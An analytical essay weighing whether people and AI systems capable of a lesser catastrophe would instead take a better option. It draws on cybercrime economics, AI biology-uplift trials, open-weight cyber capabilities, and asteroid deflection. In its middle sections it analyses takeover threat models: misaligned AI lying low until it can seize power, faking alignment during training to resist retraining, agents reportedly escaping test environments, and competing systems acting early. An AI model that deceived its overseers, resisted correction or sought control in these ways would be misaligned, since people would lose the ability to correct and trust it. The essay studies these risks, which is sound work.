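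The table in Mickens's column has three kinds of attacker, with organised criminals between the vengeful former partner and Mossad. He thinks a strong password and common sense are enough protection against these criminals. That was more plausible for the spammers he had in mind than it is for criminals who now rent infostealers, because infostealers steal session cookies, which work however strong the password is.

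### Attacks that don't pay

Cormac Herley, also of Microsoft, argues more carefully for a similar conclusion in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016). He starts from the fact that most internet users neglect most security advice and come to no regular harm. This would be impossible if every user faced a determined attacker who tried everything. But the two billion users of the time would outnumber even two million cybercriminals, about a third of the number of software developers, by a thousand to one.

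Criminals who want money need their average gain to exceed their average cost, counting failed attempts and the cost of finding victims. Herley therefore separates attacks that scale from attacks that don't. An attack scales if doubling the number of people attacked adds very little to the cost, as with spam or a virus that spreads by itself. Everyone has to defend against attacks that scale. Most kinds of attack need some effort for each victim, and he looks among these for attacks that people can ignore. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), an earlier Microsoft paper, gives the example of a dog's name, which may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account. Learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

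A criminal could look for the few victims worth the effort, but they are hard to pick out. Let *d* be the fraction of people an attack would pay off against, and *T* the fraction of attempts that have to succeed for the criminal to break even. The criminal needs some visible sign of a good victim that satisfies

(share of good victims with the sign) ÷ (share of other people with the sign) ≥ *T*/*d*

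when *d* is small. If one person in 10,000 is a good victim and one attempt in 20 has to succeed, the sign must be 500 times as common among good victims as among everyone else. For comparison, Herley cites figures for mammograms in which a positive result is about 14.5 times as common among women with cancer as among women without it. A criminal with a sign as good as that would find one good victim in about 690 attempts, not one in 20.

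Access is also hard to turn into money. Banks can reverse fraudulent transfers, so thieves need accomplices to receive the money and send it on in a form that can't be reversed. Each accomplice can be used for only one or two transfers. Herley concludes that the shortage of accomplices, not of stolen passwords, limits the business. He also cites an estimate that a network of hijacked computers sending a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its operators only $2.7 million.

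This argument shows that the intermediate range can contain many people who could cause a failure but few who would profit from it, even if attackers have no better option. In the example of 100 attackers, if 20 of the 30 middling ones wanted only money and couldn't make any from the failure, it would do 100 units of harm instead of 300.

One limit of Herley's test as a reason to ignore an attack is that it averages over a population. An attack that is unprofitable against most people may be very profitable against a few who are visibly rich. Herley's earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, finds that an attacker who puts effort into each victim needs value to be visible and concentrated among a few people. Herley therefore suggests that people in groups that criminals can identify should spend more on defence, and that the rest need not.

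Herley's argument is also limited to attackers who want money. He discusses the journalist Matt Honan, whose attackers got into his Twitter and iTunes accounts and then wiped several of his devices. Honan felt lucky that they hadn't gone on to his bank account. Herley thinks he was almost certainly wrong, because anyone who tried to make money from that access would probably have been disappointed. But these attackers weren't trying to make money, and they did a good deal of damage with moderate skill and several hours' work. Herley leaves open who is most at risk from such attackers.

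### The dilemma about AI and misuse

Some people dismiss the danger that AI will help people do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon, by arguing that anyone skilled enough to use its help doesn't need it.

This is the dominance argument with "do it without the model" as the better option. Let *m* be the least skill with which someone could succeed using the model, and *s* the least skill with which someone could succeed alone. People at *s* or above don't need the model, and people below *m* can't succeed even with it. Both halves of the dilemma may be true, but they cover everyone only if nobody has a skill level of at least *m* but below *s*.

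That range probably includes science graduates who can follow expert advice and recognise a bad answer, but couldn't have worked out the plan alone. If the model lowers the skill required at all, then *m* is below *s* and the range exists. This doesn't establish how many people are in it or how many of them want to do harm. The dilemma can't be used to estimate either number, because it rests on the assumption that nobody is in the range.

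Another problem with the first half of the argument is that capable adversaries can benefit from help they don't need. An expert who could finish a project alone in a year might finish it with a model in three months, or might attempt it only because the shorter project seems less risky. The same applies to Herley's criminals. A skilled fraudster can already research one victim without AI, but if a model can research a million victims at little extra cost, a previously unprofitable attack can become profitable on a large scale.

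### A trial in the laboratory

The most direct test of the second half is to give novices a model and measure how much more they achieve than they would without it. This increase is called uplift. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people to work with the internet alone or with the internet and leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The filters that block dangerous requests were switched off.

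The participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together represent the skills needed to make a virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 |
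| Completed the task with the clearest difference | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Same task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |

The first row shows no benefit, and the difference in the second could be chance (P = 0.059). The third is statistically significant (P = 0.025), but it leaves out the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in any other task.

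Hong and colleagues' unplanned analysis of all the tasks combined suggests that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have made no difference or even reduced success, but it is unlikely to have made success much more than two and a half times as likely on average. Participants with AI also got further. For 21 of the 22 steps tracked, a higher share of participants completed the step with AI than without it.

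The null result is weak evidence that AI gives no help, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Some of their other findings support the second half of the dilemma. The models often gave wrong answers in one of the harder tasks, and participants with AI asked for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or ask a good follow-up question. People who used the models more did no better on the one task where this could be checked, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI came to see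 it as less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The same explanation counts against the first half. Hong and colleagues point out that experts can judge a model's answers and use the good ones in their work, which may be why other studies have found that AI speeds up trained researchers. If so, skill and AI assistance complement each other, and the people who gain most may be noticeably more skilled than novices.

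### A trial on the screen

Novices have gained much more from AI when the work stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each worked either with AI or without it throughout.

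Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) and did significantly better on nearly all the tasks. In one set, every participant received the published paper describing the key method. Zhang and colleagues think this probably reduced the difference that AI could make.

The novices with AI did better than experts who had the internet but no AI on three of the four sets where the two groups could be compared. This comparison favours the novices, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that people who need a model's help cannot use it.

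The models alone often scored higher than novices using them. The novices must therefore have ignored or spoiled some good answers, as the dilemma would predict, but the good answers they did use still led to a large improvement. Most participants (89.6%) also reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

The two trials measured different things. Accuracy on written questions can quadruple without much change in manual skill, and Hong and colleagues tested tasks that require both knowledge and manual skill. Their trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so it doesn't show that even the few participants who succeeded could have completed a real project. Both trials used models from 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case as models improve and people learn to use them.

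### The people left out of novice trials

Neither trial directly tested people of middling skill. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory work. On the one task where they could check, they found no sign that prior experience in biology changed the effect of AI. But 84% of their participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point experience scale, so the trial had few people with much experience in whom to detect a difference.

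These invented numbers show how much a trial of novices, or of experts, could miss:

| Group | People trying | Success alone | Success with AI | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 | 1% | 1.4% | 4 |
| People with some training | 100 | 20% | 40% | 20 |
| Experts | 10 | 90% | 92% | 0.2 |

More than four fifths of the extra successes come from the middle row. The novices improve by a factor of 1.4, but their success rate starts so low that a trial with 75 people in each group would produce, on average, about one success per group. The experts hardly improve. Someone who saw only the novice and expert rows might well believe the dilemma.

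Developers have also run their own trials. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic tested novices over extended periods before releasing Claude 3.7 and Claude 4. The trials found notable uplift in work related to acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. But they say earlier uplift studies had extremely small samples, such as 8 to 10 people. With five people in each group, even four successes with AI against one without would not be statistically significant, because a gap at least that large in AI's favour would arise by chance about one time in ten. Trials this small can detect a very large effect, but finding no effect in one provides little reassurance.

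Developers' thresholds separate help to novices from help to experts. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model is graded "high" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It is graded "critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can do the work without people. The grades cover different harms because experts can often produce known threats already but may need help to invent new ones.

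OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which many of the people in these trials lacked. Half of Hong and colleagues' participants came from biological fields, a third from other sciences and engineering, and the rest from the humanities and elsewhere. A trial that includes people without a technical background may therefore find less uplift than OpenAI's novices would get. A company that wants to know whether a model has crossed this threshold should test the most skilled people who fit the definition, such as graduates with a year or two in a laboratory, as well as the least skilled.

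### How soon others get the same help

A developer can refuse requests, watch for suspicious use and close accounts, but only for models that run on its own computers. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without those controls. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks it received.

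Downloadable AI models are not far behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, found that the best downloadable model, GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier. An earlier report from the British government's AI Security Institute, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put the gap at four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two estimates use different tests and models, so they don't show that the gap has widened again.

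An attacker who can't get past a leading company's safeguards may therefore have to wait only about half a year to get similar help without safeguards. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries. On his reading, the agencies no longer believe that anyone can keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious people, and they want organisations to prepare.

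The benchmark scores measure what models can do, but the laboratory trial suggests that a middling user may not be able to do as much with one. This caution applies less to hacking, where the work happens on a screen and a model can do much of it itself. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on Firefox for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. An attacker still has to set up the model, find victims and profit from the result. But if the model supplies the rarest skill, people who could already do the rest move into the intermediate range.

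## AI systems with uneven abilities

When a person misuses AI, the harmful aim comes from the person and some of the skill comes from the model. A misaligned AI system, one whose aims differ from those its developers intended, could have both the aim and the skill. Writers on AI risk have imagined such systems causing exotic catastrophes, for example by designing a deadly virus or building machines that copy themselves. A sceptic can respond with what we will call the takeover argument, that any system able to do this could take control of the world by simpler means, and would prefer to, so we can ignore the exotic catastrophes.

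*Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018), a summary of a longer book chapter, describes simpler means that an AI system might use, which don't require it to escape from its owners or invent a weapon. In one scenario, Google starts to base its strategy on the system's advice and grows more powerful as a result. The system nudges the company into increasingly questionable actions and secretly sabotages other people's AI projects, until Google dominates the world.

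The takeover argument is about a single AI system that has both options and chooses between them. Christiano's argument about nanotechnology instead depends on what other AI systems do first.

### The mirror image

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky uses similar reasoning to reach the much more alarming conclusion that a sufficiently intelligent system with even a modest channel to the outside world would easily gain overpowering abilities that do not depend on human infrastructure. In his usual example, the system develops nanotechnology by getting onto the internet, e-mailing an order for proteins to a company that makes them to specification, and bribing or persuading somebody to mix them. He calls this a "lower-bound model" because a system more intelligent than he is could do at least this well. On this view, refuting the example would show only that the system would use a different route.

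*Contra EY*, a reply from about a week later, remarks that Yudkowsky is not very interested in exactly how AI would destroy humanity. *The Problem*, a later essay from MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, gives a reason for this. People could anticipate a hundred new ways for a superintelligent system to attack and still have barely begun the list. The system could also prepare several attacks at once, and only one would have to work.

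The sceptic and Yudkowsky both assume that the system has another option at least as good as the exotic one. If it does, its best payoff stays the same even if a defender blocks the exotic option or a critic proves it impossible. The sceptic concludes that the exotic catastrophe doesn't matter, and Yudkowsky concludes that refuting it doesn't help. Both can be right, because the exotic option adds nothing to the total risk, which could still be high because of the other options. A sceptic who says that an AI able to build nanotechnology would have easier ways to take over has accepted much of what Yudkowsky believes about that AI.

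The takeover argument depends on the assumption holding for more systems than Yudkowsky's claim does. Yudkowsky writes about systems with "sufficiently high cognitive powers", so he can choose whatever level of ability his claim requires. The sceptic has to show that even the weakest system able to cause the catastrophe could take control instead.

### How much a refutation should reassure

Refuting an example can still provide evidence against the general claim. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that some future system could overpower humanity, and that the nanotechnology route would work for 90% of the systems able to do so and for none of the others. Learning that the route fails should lower the estimate from 50% to about 9%. If the analyst had expected the route to work for only 20% of capable systems, the estimate should fall only to about 44%.

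Yudkowsky picked nanotechnology because people had analysed it in some detail and he thought it definitely looked physically attainable. That is closer to the 90% case, so a sound refutation of the example should reassure his readers somewhat. It would reassure them less if they believed the general claim for other reasons and treated the example as an illustration.

The reason for rejecting one route also matters, because it may weaken others. The full title of *Contra EY* includes the question of whether AI can destroy us "without trial & error". If new technology always requires slow experiments, that would hold back new weapons and engineered microbes as well as nanotechnology. MIRI accepts part of this point. A civilisation that thought 10,000 times as fast as ours would not necessarily develop technology 10,000 times as fast, just as a car that went 100 times as fast would not let its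 owner shop for groceries 100 times as fast. But MIRI expects fast thinkers to need fewer tests, in the way that designers of space probes plan carefully and run cheap simulations. In any case, slow experiments would hardly hinder an AI that gains power by giving a company good advice.

An observer can also predict who will win without predicting how. MIRI compares a superintelligent system to Stockfish, a chess program that people cannot beat even though they can see the whole board. The comparison is persuasive about skill, but a chess game starts with equal forces. A program left with only its king cannot win, however well it plays. What an AI system could do therefore depends partly on the money, machines and access it starts with. MIRI expects developers to provide much of this, because an AI without access to the world would be useless to them.

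### What is simple for a machine

Reach, the premise that whoever can cause the failure can also take the better option, is often based on experience with people. Someone who can find an unknown flaw in an operating system can almost certainly also write a polite e-mail, remember a plan from one week to the next and notice when a colleague is suspicious. People acquire these abilities in a familiar order, so an observer who sees the hard ability can assume the easy ones.

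Stockfish plays chess better than any person but has no other skills. MIRI expects weak AI systems to have "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills". It also argues that an AI spends little time at human level in any one skill. In Go, AI went from never having won a match against the worst human professionals to never losing one against the best within a year. If every skill improves this abruptly but at a different time, an AI system will be far better than people at some things and still worse at others until the last skills catch up.

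The previous table of weak, middling and strong attackers used a single number for ability. The next one uses three, on an invented scale from 0 to 10, to compare a destructive cyberattack with gaining control of a large institution:

| Skill | Needed for the cyberattack | Needed for control | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | 8 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Planning over months | 3 | 7 | 4 | 8 |
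| Deceiving people | 2 | 7 | 3 | 8 |

System P can carry out the cyberattack but cannot gain control, and the reverse is true of System Q. Neither is simply more advanced, although Q has the higher average ability. A sceptic who calls gaining control the easier option is thinking of people, who mostly find it easier to mislead a colleague than to break into a power company's computers, but for P the cyberattack is easier.

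Reach is certain to hold for every possible system only if control requires no more of any skill than the cyberattack does. Otherwise, how often Reach holds depends on how strongly the skills are correlated. Suppose control takes five skills, and each is found in 80% of the systems that can carry out the cyberattack. If the same 80% have all five skills, Reach holds for 80% of the systems. If the skills are independent, it holds for only 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

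MIRI's point about the number of routes supports the opposite conclusion. If there were five unrelated ways to gain control, each open to 33% of these systems, about 86% would have at least one. But the routes are unlikely to be unrelated, because most probably require planning and some ability to deal with people. A system that lacks those skills may be unable to use any of the five.

A system might also get the missing skill from someone else. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI has no hands, so it pays a person to mix the proteins. Sotala lists reasons why people might give an AI power without being deceived, including profit, pressure from competitors, confidence that the AI is safe, and desperation when close to death. This makes gaining control easier than the table suggests. But a company has little reason to let a system set its strategy if it hacks brilliantly but plans badly, so people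 are most likely to give power to systems with fewer gaps.

### How uneven are current systems?

AI systems have improved at hacking faster than at many other skills. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. Anthropic had announced the model about five months before the paper and given it to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By September 2026, GLM-5.3, the downloadable Chinese model, also had strong abilities of this kind.

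AI systems have not yet replaced the people who do AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027. They define its arrival roughly as the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team in the world without AI.

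They also estimate the AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments are worth running. After they fitted their model to recent progress, its median result put this on par with a median human researcher in September 2026. The estimate is indirect, and the group is still working out why its model failed to predict the recent acceleration. But if the estimate is roughly right, systems that can find and exploit software flaws on a large scale have only ordinary judgement about what to investigate.

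The two biology trials found a similar contrast in models from 2025, which did well on written problems but often gave wrong answers in one of the harder laboratory tasks. Someone who had seen only the written scores might have assumed the models could guide a beginner through the practical work.

Some people dismiss superintelligence altogether because of this unevenness, arguing that intelligence is not a single quantity. Sotala answers that an AI doesn't need to surpass people in every dimension, only in the ones that make it dangerous. This also weakens the takeover argument, because a system may have the skills to cause a catastrophe but lack the others it would need to take control.

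### Catastrophe without control

Sotala distinguishes two levels of power that discussions of AI takeover often treat as one. A decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term, is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. A major strategic advantage is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. Sotala counts a risk as catastrophic if it might seriously damage human well-being across the world and kill ten million people or more.

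The takeover argument assumes that an AI able to cause a catastrophe could also take control. Yet an AI could kill hundreds of millions of people in an attack that failed to put it in charge, or that destroyed the AI as well. To take control, it would have to survive, deal with everyone who resists and keep rivals from catching up, but it may not need to do any of these things to cause a catastrophe.

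Sotala calls the abilities that could do such damage "crucial capabilities" and concentrates on three: social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. The level at which each becomes dangerous depends on the world's defences. A biological attack that would be devastating today might do little harm once governments were better at containing outbreaks. That level can also be low for someone in the right position. A person with authority over a nuclear arsenal would need only ordinary human intelligence to start a world war, and the same might be true of an AI system given that authority.

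A catastrophe of this kind could also lead to something worse. Sotala suggests that it might contribute to "global turbulence", in which institutions struggle and governments find it harder to cooperate or plan ahead. People would then be less able to contain the next AI system that got out of control. An analyst who counts only the direct deaths from a failed takeover would miss this risk.

### Why a weaker system might not wait

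The sceptic has a good answer to the gap between the two advantages. A system that can cause a catastrophe but cannot yet take control can do better by waiting until it can. Sotala asks, "why act any earlier than that?" MIRI considers lying low until there is a chance to seize power so obvious a strategy that even fairly unintelligent people can manage it. If every system can wait, this restores Reach throughout the intermediate range.

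Waiting is only worthwhile if the opportunity is likely to last. Let *p* be a system's chance of taking control if it tries now, and *P* its chance if it waits until it is stronger. Let *k* be the probability that it still has the opportunity by then. If nothing except control is worth anything to the system, it does better to act now when

*p* > *k* × *P*

If *p* is 5% and *P* is 60%, the system should act now whenever it thinks *k* is below one twelfth, or about 8%. An attempt that will almost certainly fail can therefore be its best option.

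Sotala's main reason for a low *k* is competition. Two AI systems might each be able to gain a decisive advantage with enough preparation, but the longer one prepares, the more likely the other is to move first. Each therefore has reason to act when its overall chance of success is highest, even if that chance is slim. In one of Sotala's scenarios, "The wars of the desperate AIs", developers build many moderately capable systems. Several attack because they expect a more capable rival to appear, and they do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

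Competing AI systems can also give each other reasons to act early. A system that expects its rival to act early has less to gain from waiting, and the rival can reason the same way. This holds even if the system only thinks that a rival probably exists.

Retraining could have the same effect as a rival. MIRI argues that a system pursuing a goal would treat any change to that goal as an obstacle, because its successor would no longer pursue the original goal. A system that expects its developers to retrain or replace it within months may therefore have a low *k*. It could raise *k* by behaving as its developers want during training, if it can still keep its own goals.

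A weaker system may also want something less than control. Sotala suggests that it might only try to gain more autonomy or prepare to resist takeovers by more powerful systems. These aims require less ability, so the system could reasonably act on them sooner. Grace (2022) notes in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that some goals are easy to satisfy or concern only the near future. A system that cares only about what happens this month gains nothing by waiting to take control next year.

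Having something to lose makes a system more patient. Let *w* be what the system expects to get if it loses its opportunity without ever having attacked, as a share of what control would be worth. If a failed attack leaves it with nothing, acting now is better only when

*p* > *k* × *P* + (1 − *k*) × *w*

With *p* at 5%, *P* at 60% and *k* at only 5%, a system with nothing to lose expects 0.05 from acting and 0.03 from waiting, so it acts. If *w* is 0.04, perhaps because people will go on using AI for purposes the system partly shares, waiting is worth 0.068 and the system waits. Small changes in what a system expects can therefore decide whether the sceptic's prediction is right, and tests of the system's abilities cannot measure those expectations.

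Two cases from 2026 bear on whether weaker systems will be patient. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, by Højmark and Newman (2026) for the safety lab Apollo Research, reports that the model occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions will influence future models, apparently to protect goals it thinks its developers intended. That summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

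The first case gives the sceptic some support, since a misaligned system that reasoned this way would be better able to preserve its goals and wait. The second counts against the expectation that AI systems will do no serious harm until they can win. The agents broke into outside organisations even though they were far from able to seize control of anything larger than a few computer systems. They could do this without wanting control or having a long-term plan.

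### How long the intermediate range might last

A proponent of the takeover argument can accept that the intermediate range exists but reply that AI systems will soon pass through it. If a system that can cause a catastrophe is replaced within weeks by one that can take control, the first has little time to act, and defenders should prepare for the second.

Recent forecasts make this reply hard to dismiss. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated in the autumn of 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given that figure a probability below 4%. They now see a 35–65% chance that AI will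 be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

How much danger the range contains depends on the number of systems in it as well as on the time they take to cross it:

exposure = (width of the range ÷ speed of progress) × number of systems deployed within it

METR's time horizon provides a rough unit for the width of the range. It is the length of the tasks, measured by how long they take people, that an AI system completes half the time. If taking control requires a time horizon 32 times as long as causing the catastrophe does, the range is five doublings wide, because 2⁵ is 32. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates how long each doubling took in earlier years, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives later figures of 4 and 4.5 months.

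| Time for one doubling | Basis | Time to cross the range |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Greenblatt, longer-term average | 35 months |
| 135 days | Greenblatt, 2025 | 22 months |
| 4 months | Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2026 | 20 months |
| 2 months | Invented, for twice the April speed | 10 months |

Even at the fastest of these speeds, crossing the range takes most of a year. It would take only two months if the range were one doubling wide, and nobody knows how wide it is.

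Forecast dates give another rough estimate. Suppose AI systems entered the range when Claude Mythos Preview appeared in the spring of 2026 and will leave it when AI surpasses experts at virtually all tasks. Under the forecast by Lifland and colleagues, there is a 35–65% chance that they will spend less than about 20 months in the range. Both end points are debatable, because the ability to build exploits may not be enough to kill ten million people, and an AI might be able to take control before it surpasses experts at nearly everything.

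Faster progress doesn't necessarily reduce exposure, because the number of systems may grow at the same time. Four systems that each take 35 months to cross the range spend a total of 140 system-months in it, while twenty systems that each take 10 months spend 200. If each system has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any month, independently of the others, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 13% in the slow case and 18% in the fast one.

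How to count systems depends on the danger. A developer may run a million copies of a model, all with the same training and possibly the same flaws. If the danger is that a model decides to attack, the copies will probably tend to decide alike, so the number of different models is the better count. But if the danger is an unlucky sequence of events, every copy running in a new situation adds another chance of one, and the relevant number could be far larger than twenty.

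The estimate also assumes that all AI systems move through the range together. But an existing model keeps roughly the same abilities, apart from what people add with better tools or further training. Developers can retire a model that runs on their own computers but cannot recall one that people have downloaded, so a downloadable model that is in the range at release may stay there for as long as anyone runs it. Downloadable models are also about half a year behind the leaders in hacking, so new ones would keep entering the range after the leading systems had left it.

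The sceptic can reply that these older models will matter less once much stronger systems exist. The stronger systems may already have taken control if they are misaligned, and if they do what people want, they can help people find and stop the weaker ones. This is reasonable for attacks that defenders can block with better software. It is less reassuring when attacks are much easier to launch than to stop, or when the strong systems' owners protect only themselves.

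Uneven abilities are another reason to doubt the fast crossing. AI systems leave the range only when they have every skill that control requires, so the last skill to arrive determines the date. Suppose AI systems can already carry out a cyberattack, and will gain the planning needed for control in 12 months, the necessary skill at deception in 6, and the ability to run power stations and factories without people in 40. If software progress doubles in speed, planning and deception may arrive in 6 and 3 months. The range still lasts 40 months unless factories and robots also improve faster. METR's time horizon mainly measures software tasks, so it could double every few weeks without shortening the range much. However, an AI that could control people would not need to run the factories itself, so the range would end once it could plan and deceive well enough.

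The estimate implies that a pause in AI development would add risk if it began while systems were in the intermediate range, because it would keep them there longer. Lifland and colleagues want the industry to pause, followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. With twenty systems and the same 0.1% monthly risk, a year's pause would add 240 system-months and an expected 0.24 catastrophes. At ten million deaths each, that is 2.4 million expected deaths.

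The pause could still be well worthwhile. If a takeover would kill all eight billion people, reducing its probability by 0.03 percentage points would save as many lives on average as would be lost to the longer exposure. Developers could also use the year to lower the monthly risk, for example by withdrawing the most dangerous systems or improving defences against the attacks they could carry out. To do that, they would have to study the lesser catastrophes that, under the takeover argument, they should ignore.

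## Attackers who do not take their best option

An agent in the intermediate range causes the lesser failure because it has no better option. Other agents have a better option but do not take it. For them, the Reach premise holds, but either the Preference premise or the Choice premise does not.

Suppose someone breaks the lock on a door beside an open window. A burglar who enjoys beating locks may have done it. Preference fails here because his goal is unusual. The lock is not a dominated option for him, since the window offers no challenge. Another burglar may have wanted only the silver and never thought of trying the window. The lock was a dominated option for him, but he chose it through poor judgement, so Choice fails. Choice also fails if a delivery driver accidentally reversed into the door, because nobody chose to break the lock.

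All of these possibilities come up in a long debate about asteroids. In a real case, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent years on difficult ways of killing people although it already had simple ones.

### Steering asteroids into the Earth

The planetary scientists Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994) that anyone who can push an asteroid off a collision course with Earth can also push a harmless asteroid onto one.

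Sagan and Ostro compared this danger with the natural one. An asteroid about 1.5 kilometres across would probably kill more than a billion people, but such impacts happen only once every few hundred thousand years. They put the odds against finding one due to hit in the twenty-first century at about 5,000 to 1. Averaged over time, such impacts would kill roughly 3,000 people a year, compared with the 3 million or so that smoking was killing each year at the time.

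Chances to misuse the technology would come much more often. Sagan and Ostro estimated that about 2,000 asteroids at least a kilometre wide cross the Earth's orbit, of which astronomers then knew about 100. Among those 100, about one a century would pass close enough for somebody to steer it into the Earth. Making 1991 OA, one of the best candidates, hit in 2070 would take nuclear explosions totalling about 60 megatons, little more than the yield of the largest bomb ever tested. If a proposed survey found nearly all of the 2,000, an attacker might have to wait only a few years for a suitable one.

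If twenty times as many asteroids were known, there would be about 20 opportunities a century to misuse the technology, and a 1 in 5,000 chance per century of needing it for defence. That is about 100,000 opportunities for misuse for every occasion for defence. The ratio is rough, partly because it counts some asteroids slightly too small to cause a global catastrophe.

Suppose that deflection technology would stop every natural asteroid impact, and that an asteroid aimed at Earth would kill as many people as a natural one. The technology would then kill more people than it saved if people took more than one in 100,000 of the opportunities to misuse it. The argument that attackers have better weapons therefore justifies dismissing the danger only if it holds in almost every case.

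Sagan and Ostro wrote that madmen exist and sometimes lead modern industrial states. They gave the example of Hitler, who in 1945 ordered the destruction of what Germans would need to survive. They also feared religious fanatics, people seeking revenge for ethnic violence, and incompetent or careless technicians. Such technicians are a danger even if every government and terrorist group prefers other weapons.

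They advised carrying out the survey but putting off work on deflection until astronomers found a threatening asteroid, which would probably give decades of warning. They did not assume as much warning for comets from the outer solar system, which may give only a few months, and they thought a defence against those comets was probably more than civilisation could afford.

### The reply to Sagan and Ostro

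In 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and showed that deflection can work. Christian Ruhl argues in *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, written for the donor advisory organisation Founders Pledge, that Sagan and Ostro overstated the risk.

He lists the weapon's drawbacks for a military power. An asteroid could destroy the attacker's friends along with territory worth capturing. The attacker has to wait for a suitable object, can use it only once and would find it hard to hide. Even a very fast asteroid, moving at 240,000 miles an hour, would take more than 24 days to cover the average distance from Mars to the Earth. By then, the defenders might have pushed it away, or the political dispute might have changed completely.

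Ruhl also argues that aiming an asteroid is harder than deflecting one. A defender only has to make it miss the Earth, while an attacker has to hit one small target in a very large space, so getting better at deflection doesn't necessarily mean getting better at aiming.

Some groups might want to kill nearly everyone, so an indiscriminate weapon would suit them. Ruhl answers that anyone able to deflect a large asteroid alone could probably build simpler weapons of mass destruction, and that contagious biological weapons would be much cheaper. He expects advanced civilisations in the distant future to have better weapons, such as reusable energy beams that travel at the speed of light.

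Preston, Johnson and colleagues (2002) had reached a similar judgement in *Space Weapons Earth Wars*, a RAND study for the US Air Force. They estimated that the infrastructure for asteroid weapons would cost at least ten times as much as developing and producing nuclear weapons, and that chemical and biological weapons were much cheaper still. An asteroid attack would also take months to carry out after the decision to launch it. They concluded that the idea would probably stay "safely in the realm of science fiction".

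But they wrote that asteroids might be of only academic interest to nations that already had nuclear weapons and of more practical interest to others, depending on how hard it was to get a nuclear arsenal or an equivalent.

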